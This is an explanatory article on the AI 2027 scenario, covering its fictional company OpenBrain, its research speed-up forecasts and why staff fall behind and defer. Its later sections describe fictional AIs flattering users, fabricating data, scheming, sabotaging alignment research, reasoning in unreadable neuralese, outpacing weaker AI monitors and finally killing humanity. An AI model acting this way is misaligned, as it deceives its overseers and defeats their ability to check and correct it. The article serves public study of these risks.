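# The human employees of OpenBrain in the AI 2027 scenario

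## The scenario and its fictional company

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research and eventually builds ones that are better at that research than any of its employees. OpenBrain's employees are unnamed minor characters, but much of the plot depends on what they can contribute once the AIs do the job better, and on whether they will stop using a system they no longer understand.

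### Authors, method and aim

The authors released the scenario through the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit funded by donations and grants. Kokotajlo, its executive director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which the team says got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and AI models that reason step by step in text. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that he joined as a part-time volunteer the October before publication. He rewrote the team's material as a story, so readers can't always tell whether a detail of office life comes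 from the forecasting or the retelling.

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements that support the main forecasts. They cover computing power, when AI will reach superhuman coding, how fast it will improve after that, what goals it will have, and security. None is about how employees and executives behave under pressure. That part of the story seems to rest on the exercises, the comments and the team's own experience, including Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI.

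The authors say they aim for predictive accuracy. They do not recommend the scenario, and they reject many of the choices that the characters make in both endings. They also don't claim that events will unfold in exactly this way. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue with, even if each one is unlikely.

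The title causes some confusion about dates. In a November 2025 note on the website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors explain that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come years before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's median for superhuman coding, for example, was 2030. The authors have since revised their dates more than once.

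Nearly everything that happens to OpenBrain's employees happens in 2027, where the forecast is less certain. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and progress accelerates beyond those trends. AI 2027 estimates that progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

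### OpenBrain, its rivals and its AI systems

OpenBrain is a fictional company, used in AI 2027 to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario places the other leading firms three to nine months behind it. AI 2027 never gives an exact headcount for OpenBrain. The closest it comes is in a passage set in early 2026, which describes the company's security as typical of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people.

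Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. DeepCent has less computing power, but in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's newest model, and by September DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's leaders cite this narrow lead whenever somebody proposes slowing down.

OpenBrain's strategy is to automate as much of its own research as it can. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with the "AI R&D progress multiplier," which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than with humans alone. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so a company whose AIs write code a hundred times faster than its engineers would have a multiplier far below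 100.

The multiplier covers algorithms only, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. By the authors' estimate that is about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, or "compute", and AI researchers do little to hurry the building of chips and data centres. If *m* is the multiplier and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a simple average gives the overall speed-up:

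$$\text{overall speed-up} \approx \frac{m + 1}{2}$$

With a multiplier of 10 this comes to 5.5, which fits the authors' own rounded figure of about 5.

A high multiplier also may not last. In a hypothetical example from AI 2027, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has halved every year under human researchers. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy gains ran out. Five to ten years of progress at the human pace would take a few weeks, and then progress would level off.

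OpenBrain's successive systems carry numbers. (An earlier public model, Agent-0, plays almost no part.)

| System | Enters the story | Ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Solves well-specified coding problems very fast; poor at long tasks | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments | 3 |
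| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Automates coding | 4 at first, 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | About 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one ending only | Far beyond the best human researchers; Agent-4 designs it | — |

Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) specifies that the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and that each copy must on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Agent-4 is a "superhuman AI researcher", which meets the same standard for all the intellectual work of AI research.

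Most of the gap between the two is in research taste, the skill of choosing what to study, which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to be harder to automate than coding, because a company can test whether code works far more easily than it can judge whether a research idea was good. Agent-2 is already close to the best people at engineering, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

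### How the staff direct and check the AIs

OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which lists the goals, rules and principles its AI systems should follow. OpenAI's real equivalent is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. OpenBrain trains each model to follow the Spec, but its staff can't directly check whether the training worked. They can only observe that the model seems to be following it so far. In the story, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are both misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones OpenBrain meant to give them. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which isn't always what is good. Agent-4 schemes against the company.

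Up to Agent-2, the staff have one fairly good way to follow a model's reasoning, which is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Agent-3 replaces much of this text with neuralese, AI 2027's term for long lists of numbers that the model passes back into itself. A neuralese vector holds several thousand numbers and could carry over a thousand times more information than a single word fragment, which carries about 17 bits. A company would want neuralese for this reason, but people can't read it. Researchers have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts or try to interpret the numbers with tools that only partly work.

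The story relies on a forecast that AI companies will adopt neuralese. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, but they guessed that it would become worthwhile by about April 2027. They concede that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will change for the better.

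### The people

The scenario treats OpenBrain's human employees differently depending on their jobs. The engineers, who write code and run experiments, are the first to lose their old work, when Agent-3 takes over coding, but the company keeps them on to manage teams of AIs. The top researchers stay useful longer because their research taste still helps after everyone else's contribution has dwindled.

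The safety team tests the models for dangerous abilities and tries to align them, which means making them actually follow the Spec. The executives run the company, deciding what it builds and how much weight to give the safety team's warnings. In October 2027, US government representatives join them on an Oversight Committee, which has a say in whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

Most employees don't even know what the newest systems can do. From January 2027 OpenBrain confines that knowledge to a "silo", which Kokotajlo and colleagues break down in a footnote. It holds 50 government officials and 200 people from OpenBrain:

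- 140 from the teams that make the models more capable
- 25 from security, monitoring and control
- 15 from teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities
- 10 from alignment
- 10 executives

If the company has about 3,000 employees, roughly one in fifteen is inside. Ten alignment researchers are very few for the task the plot gives them, but the number is meant to be realistic. AI 2027 estimated in 2025 that real frontier companies had between zero and a few dozen people thinking about how to align AI that surpasses humans.

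### Two endings, and three claims about the staff

The story branches in October 2027, when the Oversight Committee has to vote after the safety team finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging some of its alignment research.

In the "race" ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the Spec. Officials come to accept nearly everything Agent-5 recommends. In 2030, a successor designed jointly by Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills almost all of humanity.

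In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. It then builds a new line of models, beginning with Safer-1, that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, though in practice this means a small circle of executives and officials. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the slowdown to show what they thought was the most likely way for people to keep control from the same starting point.

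AI 2027 makes three claims about OpenBrain's employees. First, the AIs outpace them, so that by the middle of 2027 most of the staff can add nothing useful to the research. Second, they lose track of the work and can no longer follow what the AIs are doing or check it in time. Third, they rely on the AIs' judgment for more and more decisions, including the company's strategy. People can fall behind the AIs without deferring to them, however. Even in the slowdown ending, the human alignment researchers can't keep up with the AIs by April 2028, and the technical staff sit at their screens while the AIs tutor them. That ending differs from the other because six members of a committee declined to defer at the critical moment.

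## The case that the researchers would be outpaced

OpenBrain's researchers fall behind because of a feedback loop. The company uses its AIs to improve its algorithms, and better algorithms make the AIs better researchers, so they find the next improvement sooner, while the human researchers don't speed up. The AI Futures Project has the progress multiplier rise from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September.

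What happens to the staff depends on two milestones on this path. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and takes over the programming, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite human scientists to keep directing large teams of AIs that carry out their ideas. The superhuman AI researcher can do the scientists' job too. It arrives in August according to the scenario's list of milestones, though the story only introduces it as Agent-4 in September. That leaves the scientists about five months, and most of the argument is about why the interval would be so short.

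### Getting to March 2027

The starting date comes from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this "time horizon" by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In the April 2025 text, the AI Futures Project started from a horizon of 30 minutes, assumed that it would double in four months, and made each further doubling 15% easier. It put the superhuman coder at a horizon of slightly over a year. If a working year is about 2,000 hours, getting there takes 12 doublings:

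$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.85^{12}}{1 - 0.85} \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

Counting from April 2025, the 12 doublings end in March 2027. If each took four months, they would last until spring 2029, so the earlier date depends on the trend speeding up. The forecast predicts that it will, partly because AIs would be doing some of the research. It also suggests that the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is smaller, at least for people, than the step from one day to two.

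Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, were less sure. Leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up, and Jurkovic 40%. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the code produced a multiplier of about 3.1 at the halfway point, when it should have been about 1.9. The bug shifted their median date by about nine months. It doesn't affect the next part of the argument, which starts from the point where the superhuman coder already exists.

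### Why so many coders help so little

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. The AI Futures Project counts them as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, or the labour of 1.5 million such coders. Since 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers it projects for OpenBrain, the company has roughly 900 times as much coding labour as its own people could supply, but its algorithms improve only four times faster.

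The shortfall comes mainly from computing power. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, waits for the experiment to run, studies the result and decides what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about 100 times, at which point it takes almost no time and the other steps set the pace. Beyond that, more coders help mostly by getting more out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a range on each way of doing this:

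| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the best project for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where these will do | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

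The largest gain depends on how companies divide up their chips. If a company today gave its best team all of its chips instead of a fifth, the team would perhaps go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. With instant coding, the team could start the next experiment almost immediately and go nearly five times faster.

Multiplying the ranges together gives 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5, a forecast they call a guess. They agree that a million extra programmers won't make research a million times faster, and have already discounted more than 99% of the extra labour.

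### Dividing human time by the AI speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the scientists would keep their lead. They first estimate how long the company would need to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher if only people did the research and it got no more computing power. They then divide that time by the speed-up from AI, which grows as the work advances.

Their estimate of the human-only time depends on what the superhuman coder still lacks:

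- **Nothing important (15%).** The first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher already, and the gap is zero.
- **New training tasks that need no more computing power than before (25%).** People would need about two years to build and test them.
- **New training tasks that need much more computing power (30%).** Algorithms would first have to become more efficient, which takes people about five years.
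- **A scientific advance (30%).** The company might need a method that learns from far less data, for instance. This also takes about five years.

Overall, they give a 15% chance that there is no gap. If there is one, their median estimate is 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. They estimate that the scientific advance would take years rather than decades because AI research has overcome similar barriers in about a decade. They cite the progress in game-playing AIs from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which is far more data-efficient.

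For the speed-up, they use a multiplier of 5 at the superhuman coder and 25 at the superhuman AI researcher, and let it rise exponentially in between. If *x* is the share of the work already done, the multiplier at that point is 5 × 5ˣ. The calendar time is then

$$4\int_0^1 \frac{dx}{5 \cdot 5^{x}} = 4 \times \frac{1/5 - 1/25}{\ln 5} \approx 0.4 \text{ years}$$

or about five months, which takes the story from March to August. At this rate a year of human-only work takes about five weeks. If people would have needed 10 years, the top of the 80% range, the AIs and people together would need one.

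Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, slightly less than 0.4 because it includes the 15% chance of no gap. Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave a longer estimate of 0.55 years, with an upper estimate of 2.1.

The same formula reproduces the rest of the forecast, which has two more milestones. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. "Artificial superintelligence" is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

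| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Time by the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

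Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into a little over ten months. The human-only times grow because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for diminishing returns. They assume that AI reaches the level of OpenBrain's median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research and the level of its best after 15, so total effort has to grow by half. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years shown in the table.

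The last row is extremely uncertain, with an 80% range for human-only time of 2.4 to a million years. That uncertainty matters a great deal for the end of the scenario, but much less for OpenBrain's staff, who have lost their place in the research by the end of the first row.

The multipliers in the story mostly agree with this calculation. Starting from 5 in March, the formula reaches 10 after three months and 25 after almost five, matching the story's figures for June and August. The story's multiplier is slightly lower than the formula's in March, at 4, but higher in September, at 50, when the formula gives about 35. The formula reaches 50 a month later. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the events of the scenario, and that they find the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

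### Where the figure of 25 comes from

The multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher is less well supported than its importance to the argument would suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating it. One method, multiplying the separate gains together, gave 417, which they set aside as too high. They concede that this also casts some doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which came from a similar calculation.

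Another method begins with an imaginary company in which everybody works 30 times faster but the chips run at their usual speed. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. The authors had informally polled AI researchers on how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, and guessed from the answers that researchers at a leading company would work at 40% of their usual speed. That extrapolates to about 22% with a thirtieth, which reduces the 30-fold speedup to roughly 7-fold. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then lowered the result to 26 because copies of one AI share its blind spots.

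The remaining method used somebody else's survey. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster overall progress would be if their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average, because they count only progress in algorithms, and again multiplied by about 2.5 for quality, which gave 24.

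The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5, which is based on answers from eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six people answered the most important question in the poll behind the 40%, all of them AI safety researchers whose work probably needs less computing power than frontier work.

Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. If both multipliers are half as large, 2.5 and 12.5, the interval doubles to about ten months. If the multiplier stays at 5, four years of human work also take about ten months. With the original multipliers, people would stay in charge of the research for four more years only if the human-only time were about 40 years. The strongest part of the case is that the scientists' remaining time is short under a wide range of guesses, provided that AI can acquire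 the last skill they have.

### The last human skill

That skill is research taste. It matters so much because, once code takes almost no effort to produce and chips are scarce, progress depends on which experiments the company chooses to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked the same eight friends how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and about 3.25 times for the choice of experiments alone.

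Research taste is harder to train than coding because it may take months to learn whether a research direction works, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. The AI Futures Project gives these two reasons why OpenBrain keeps its engineers after March 2027, when they and the scientists supply the judgment that Agent-3 lacks.

By June most of the staff can't contribute anything useful, yet research "would slow by 50%" if OpenBrain removed all its human researchers. Both can be true if nearly all of the human contribution comes from a few of the best researchers. With a multiplier of 10, a 50% slowdown means OpenBrain would make five months of progress each month instead of ten, so its AIs working alone would already be five times as fast as its people working alone. But the people also add more than they ever did before, because 250,000 AIs can carry out their good ideas. They account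 for the other five months of progress each month, whereas without AI they would make one.

The researchers can't keep up this contribution, because the AIs learn from research that moves much faster. At ten times the usual pace, the 16 hours between leaving the office and coming back bring almost seven days of progress, which matches the scenario's description of researchers waking up to another week's worth. When the researchers propose an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks earlier and it didn't work. Three weeks at that pace is 30 weeks of ordinary research, so a scientist who was fully up to date in May would be more than half a year behind three weeks later.

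Meanwhile OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in the skill it lacks. Now that coding takes so little effort, the company can build many new training tasks. In one kind, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips and a research problem, and they score higher the more impressive their results are. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest others, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or picking the most promising breakthroughs from six months of research that the AI hasn't seen.

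OpenBrain also uses iterated distillation and amplification. It gives a model extra time, tools and copies of itself so that it produces better work than usual, then trains the model to reach the best of those results quickly. OpenBrain then repeats the process with the improved model. Early versions worked for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. The scenario assumes that by 2027 the models can judge less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a research project, well enough for the method to work there too.

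Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that better taste can speed up research even if no experiment finishes sooner. An AI that chooses experiments three times as informative makes research three times as fast. They use this to answer a common argument from Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. According to that argument, if researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments and AI can't shorten the wait, AI can at most double the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this is true only if the company keeps running the same experiments.

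They use the same reasoning for the jump from 25 to 250. A superintelligent AI researcher is two steps above the best human, each as large as the step from median to best, so the gain is 3.25 squared, or about 10 times. They see no sign that human taste is close to a limit, and guess that the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the top humans. The 1,000 figure is speculative, but an AI would make the human scientists unnecessary long before reaching it.

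### Coding and taste as separate stages

In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) replaced the timelines and takeoff calculations with a single model. The new model puts full coding automation several years later, but keeps the order in which people lose their work and specifies the mechanism more carefully.

The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This standard is easier to meet than the superhuman coder's, which requires 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed. In the second stage, AI research taste reaches the level of the best human researcher, and all the human researchers become obsolete. The third stage covers what fully automated research can do after that.

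Between the first two milestones, a company no longer needs its programmers but still needs people to choose the research. How long this lasts depends on how good the AIs' research taste is when they finish automating coding, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime. The older timelines model included only labour as an input to better algorithms. The new one also includes computing power for experiments, so additional coding helps less and less as experiments compete for the same chips.

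In the model, after full automation, better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the AI speed-up takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. AI Futures calls this a "taste-only singularity".

In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the tenth would take 4% as long as the first. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if taste were the only thing improving, so the tenth would take five times as long as the first. The doublings speed up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. The team now bases that estimate on how fast AIs have passed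 through the human range on other measures.

This makes the later part of AI 2027 less likely than it seemed in April 2025, but it weakens the claim about the staff less. Human researchers become obsolete at the end of the second stage, before the question of a taste-only singularity arises, and a company can reach that point with fast progress that falls short of a singularity.

### What the argument assumes

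For its AIs to outpace its researchers, OpenBrain has to aim them at AI research. In the story it does so from the beginning, by training Agent-1 to be especially good at this work and keeping Agent-2 in-house to concentrate on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think real companies would make the same choice because they have a strong incentive and plenty of data from their own research, and because people do this work entirely at computers. A company that put most of its AIs to work for customers would speed up its own research much less.

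The speed-up also requires enough chips. AI 2027 projects that OpenBrain will have computing power equal to about 10 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in 2027. With 5% of that, OpenBrain could run 200,000 automated researchers, each producing about 400 word fragments a second. The speed-up calculation doesn't require OpenBrain's computing power to grow further during the year.

The argument requires research taste to be trainable within a few years of human effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that this takes a scientific advance. Even then they expect it to come quickly, because they think most obstacles serious enough to block a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have blocked the superhuman coder too. Critics who expect people to remain essential to research reject this judgment about how similar the two skills are. AI 2027's own documents also differ on how much taste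 the first superhuman coder would have. The takeoff forecast puts it at about the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's researchers, while Lifland and Jurkovic expect at least the 50th percentile among researchers at leading companies, which would leave less to learn.

For the acceleration to continue, gains must compound faster than returns diminish. The takeoff forecast expresses this with a number *r*, which is how many times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles when the total research effort doubles. With no growth in computing power, AI Futures gives the length of each doubling of the speed-up, relative to the one before, as

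$$b = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, which puts *b* below 1, and slows when *r* is below 1, however good the AIs are. The 2025 forecast used values of 2.77 and 1.56 for *r* at different points, which make *b* about 0.64 and 0.78. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an earlier model of the same process, had by then lowered his best guess from 2 to 1.2, which still gives acceleration, but only narrowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their higher values rest mainly on intuition about how much an AI gains when it acquires an entirely new ability.

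Finally, the calculation starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the AI Futures Project gave the authors' median dates for that milestone as 2028 to 2030. A later start might also mean slower progress afterwards. In the December 2025 model, 35% of the simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027 then accelerate more sharply than the old forecast did, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't convinced, and suspects that AI research could speed up even more suddenly after a late start because companies would have far more computing power by then.

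## The case that the staff would lose track and defer

Managers often oversee people who are better at the work than they are, so OpenBrain's staff could keep control of the research despite being slower than the AIs. To do so, they would have to know roughly what the AIs were doing and be willing to overrule them. The AI Futures Project argues that the staff would lose track of the AIs' work and then, for fairly ordinary reasons, stop overruling them.

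### More work than people can check

In April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. The scenario doesn't specify how many days, or whether "Agent-3" here means one copy or all of them. As an illustration, suppose that one copy's day of work takes one person three days to check. In June OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies, which would produce 750,000 person-days of checking every day. If the company still had the roughly 3,000 employees of early 2026, and all of them did nothing but check, they could cover

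$$\frac{3{,}000}{250{,}000 \times 3} = 0.4\%$$

of the work. The three days and the one-copy reading are both assumptions. If the sentence means that the whole staff needs three days to check a day's work by all the copies, they could cover a third of it. They would still fall two days further behind every day.

Checking 0.4% of the work, or that of 1,000 copies a day, has some use, since auditors work from samples too. If one copy in a hundred made a certain mistake, it would turn up in the sample about ten times a day. But the staff would have only a 0.4% chance of seeing something alarming that a single copy did. They could learn what typical work looks like, but they would miss most rare events and couldn't see from a sample how thousands of results fit together. In a human company, middle managers work that out. At OpenBrain, the AIs have their own subdivisions and managers by June,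 and the human researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with the AIs' output.

Hiring more people to check would help with the volume but not the delay. During a three-day check, OpenBrain makes a month's worth of algorithmic progress at June's pace and five months' worth at September's. It also updates Agent-2 every day from January 2027 and relies on near-continuous retraining by June, so the staff may finish testing a version that the company has already replaced.

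By September, Agent-4's copies think about 50 times faster than people. If the staff met with them once a week, the copies would do about a year of thinking between meetings. The AI Futures Project compares the staff's position at this point to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. A board can approve plans and ask questions, but relies on managers to tell it what is going on.

### Reasoning that people can't read

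A small sample is useful only if people can understand it, and neuralese removes most of the reasoning they could once read. Agent-3's long-term memory becomes vectors instead of written notes, and all the agents in a company can share some of these memory banks. Alexander adds in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the AIs send each other neuralese, so researchers can't read their messages either.

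The staff can still see the code, the experiments and the final reports, but they lose an independent record of the reasons behind them. If they ask the AIs why they dropped one line of research and pursued another, the answer comes from the system the staff are trying to check.

AI 2027's forecast that a company would accept neuralese depends on how efficiently it can be trained. A model that learns from ordinary text can practise predicting every word of a sentence at the same time, because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, it has to produce each vector before it can start on the next word, which leaves expensive chips partly idle. The AI Futures Project expects neuralese to become more worthwhile because techniques will improve and companies will devote more of their training to the stages after a model has learned from existing text.

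The argument doesn't depend on neuralese. Models might learn to think in an artificial language that is efficient but hard for people to follow. Or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, which would make it a worse guide to what the AIs are doing. In all three cases, the staff would no longer have a record of the AIs' reasoning that they could both read and trust.

### Handing the checking to older AIs

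OpenBrain handles the volume by having weaker AIs, including Agent-2, read Agent-3's output and report problems to people. This keeps the human workload manageable, but it widens the gap in ability between Agent-3 and its reviewers. In April, Agent-3 is better at machine learning than most people, though not all, so OpenBrain's best researchers can still judge its work as equals. Agent-2 reads much faster than they do, but it has weaker research taste and understands less.

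The gap grows again in September, when Agent-3 has to check Agent-4. Agent-3 monitors go over every line of code, but Agent-4 is far more capable than they are, and its neuralese is as foreign to them as theirs is to people. The staff now get their information from an AI that doesn't fully understand what it is reporting on and doesn't think very carefully about how to give people an accurate picture.

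The arrangement partly works, since Agent-3 finds the anomalies that lead the alignment researchers to write a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned. After that, people at OpenBrain know enough to worry about Agent-4 but not enough to settle the matter, and a lot depends on how much they already trust the AIs.

### How the trust builds up

The staff are sceptical at first of Agent-3's advice on company strategy. They become less so over the summer of 2027, as it suggests how to divide resources and handle the government, and builds a strong record on short-term decisions. That record is a sensible reason to trust it with more short-term decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about choices whose effects are hard to judge, such as whether to trust the next model. The AI Futures Project notes that Agent-3's habit of flattery makes it less helpful with those choices.

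OpenBrain's honesty tests have a similar limit. Agent-3 passes them on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train it accordingly. Before this training, it sometimes made up data. Such incidents become rarer with training, but the staff can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear on questions without a checkable answer. When asked about the AI race, it replies that there are serious theoretical concerns about whether current methods will work for superintelligence, but that in practice they seem to be working well so far. OpenBrain's attitude is almost identical, so an employee who asks Agent-3 for a second opinion hears much the same view as the company's.

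That attitude also determines who has to prove their case. OpenBrain takes safety concerns seriously and has a team on them, but its methods seem to work, and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". The researchers disagree about whether the AIs are trying to follow instructions, to earn reward in training or to do something else, and they have no way to check. Since neither side can prove its case, the naysayers lose by default, and most people in the silo go on assuming that Agent-3 has absorbed the Spec as intended.

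There are also fewer people left to object. In May 2027 the company's defence contract starts to require security clearances, and OpenBrain fires or sidelines some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Outsiders can't make up for them because OpenBrain doesn't keep the public informed. In a footnote to the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project points out that safety researchers had warned for years about companies using AI internally to speed up AI research, because this would make it harder for people to keep up and to work out how to make AI safe. OpenBrain cites this same danger, its models' research abilities, as a reason for secrecy.

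Alexander concludes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if events move this fast, safety will depend on a company's leadership, its alignment team and its ordinary employees, who can complain or revolt. OpenBrain's employees revolt once in the scenario, in October, when their protests persuade the White House not to replace the CEO. Alexander thinks it would help if companies had to publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe to use. That could raise the number of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

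### Why the warnings don't stop the company

The evidence against Agent-4 is a set of suspicious signs that could each have an innocent explanation. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo compared it to lie detectors that keep going off but might be giving false alarms. Patel objected that lies are hard to keep consistent, so if many AIs were conspiring, one would slip up and people would catch it before it was too late. Kokotajlo replied that people do catch it in the scenario. In the race ending, they still apply a shallow fix because the evidence is inconclusive and they are in a race. His prediction is mainly about what people do after they notice something, so a clumsier AI wouldn't necessarily change it.

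Alexander suggested why they might do so little. He said that ten years ago, people would have considered an AI that lies a serious warning. Now AIs lie to their users all the time, he said, and everybody, himself included, dismisses it because they understand how training produced it. He expects companies to explain each new failure the same way and train it out, until the AI no longer makes mistakes that anyone worries about.

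Patel answered that the record supports both sides, since some problems that had alarmed safety researchers, such as getting an AI to understand what a person means by a request, went away as models improved. Alexander agreed that language models had turned out better than the systems people used to expect, though he thinks the old problems will return as companies train the models to act more independently. An executive who has watched several alarms fade therefore has some reason to expect the next one to fade, which makes the mistake in the scenario easier to believe.

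OpenBrain's leaders also worry about DeepCent, which is only two months behind. In the interview, Kokotajlo said that solving the problem properly in the slowdown ending takes a couple of months longer, so caution would use up about the entire lead. The executives think they could pause without falling behind only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme to them. Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss their fear, and said it would be "quite bad" if China got superintelligence first.

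He doubts, however, that a longer lead would make companies more careful. Even with a lead of three or six months, he expects them to carry on by default without seriously changing focus, because many people at the companies seem to be planning to do so. Some of them think the models are fine apart from a few issues they are fixing, and others are more worried but expect to solve the problems as they go. He had more faith in the companies three years earlier. As a former OpenAI researcher, he is well placed to hear such views, but this is one person's impression of his former colleagues and their peers.

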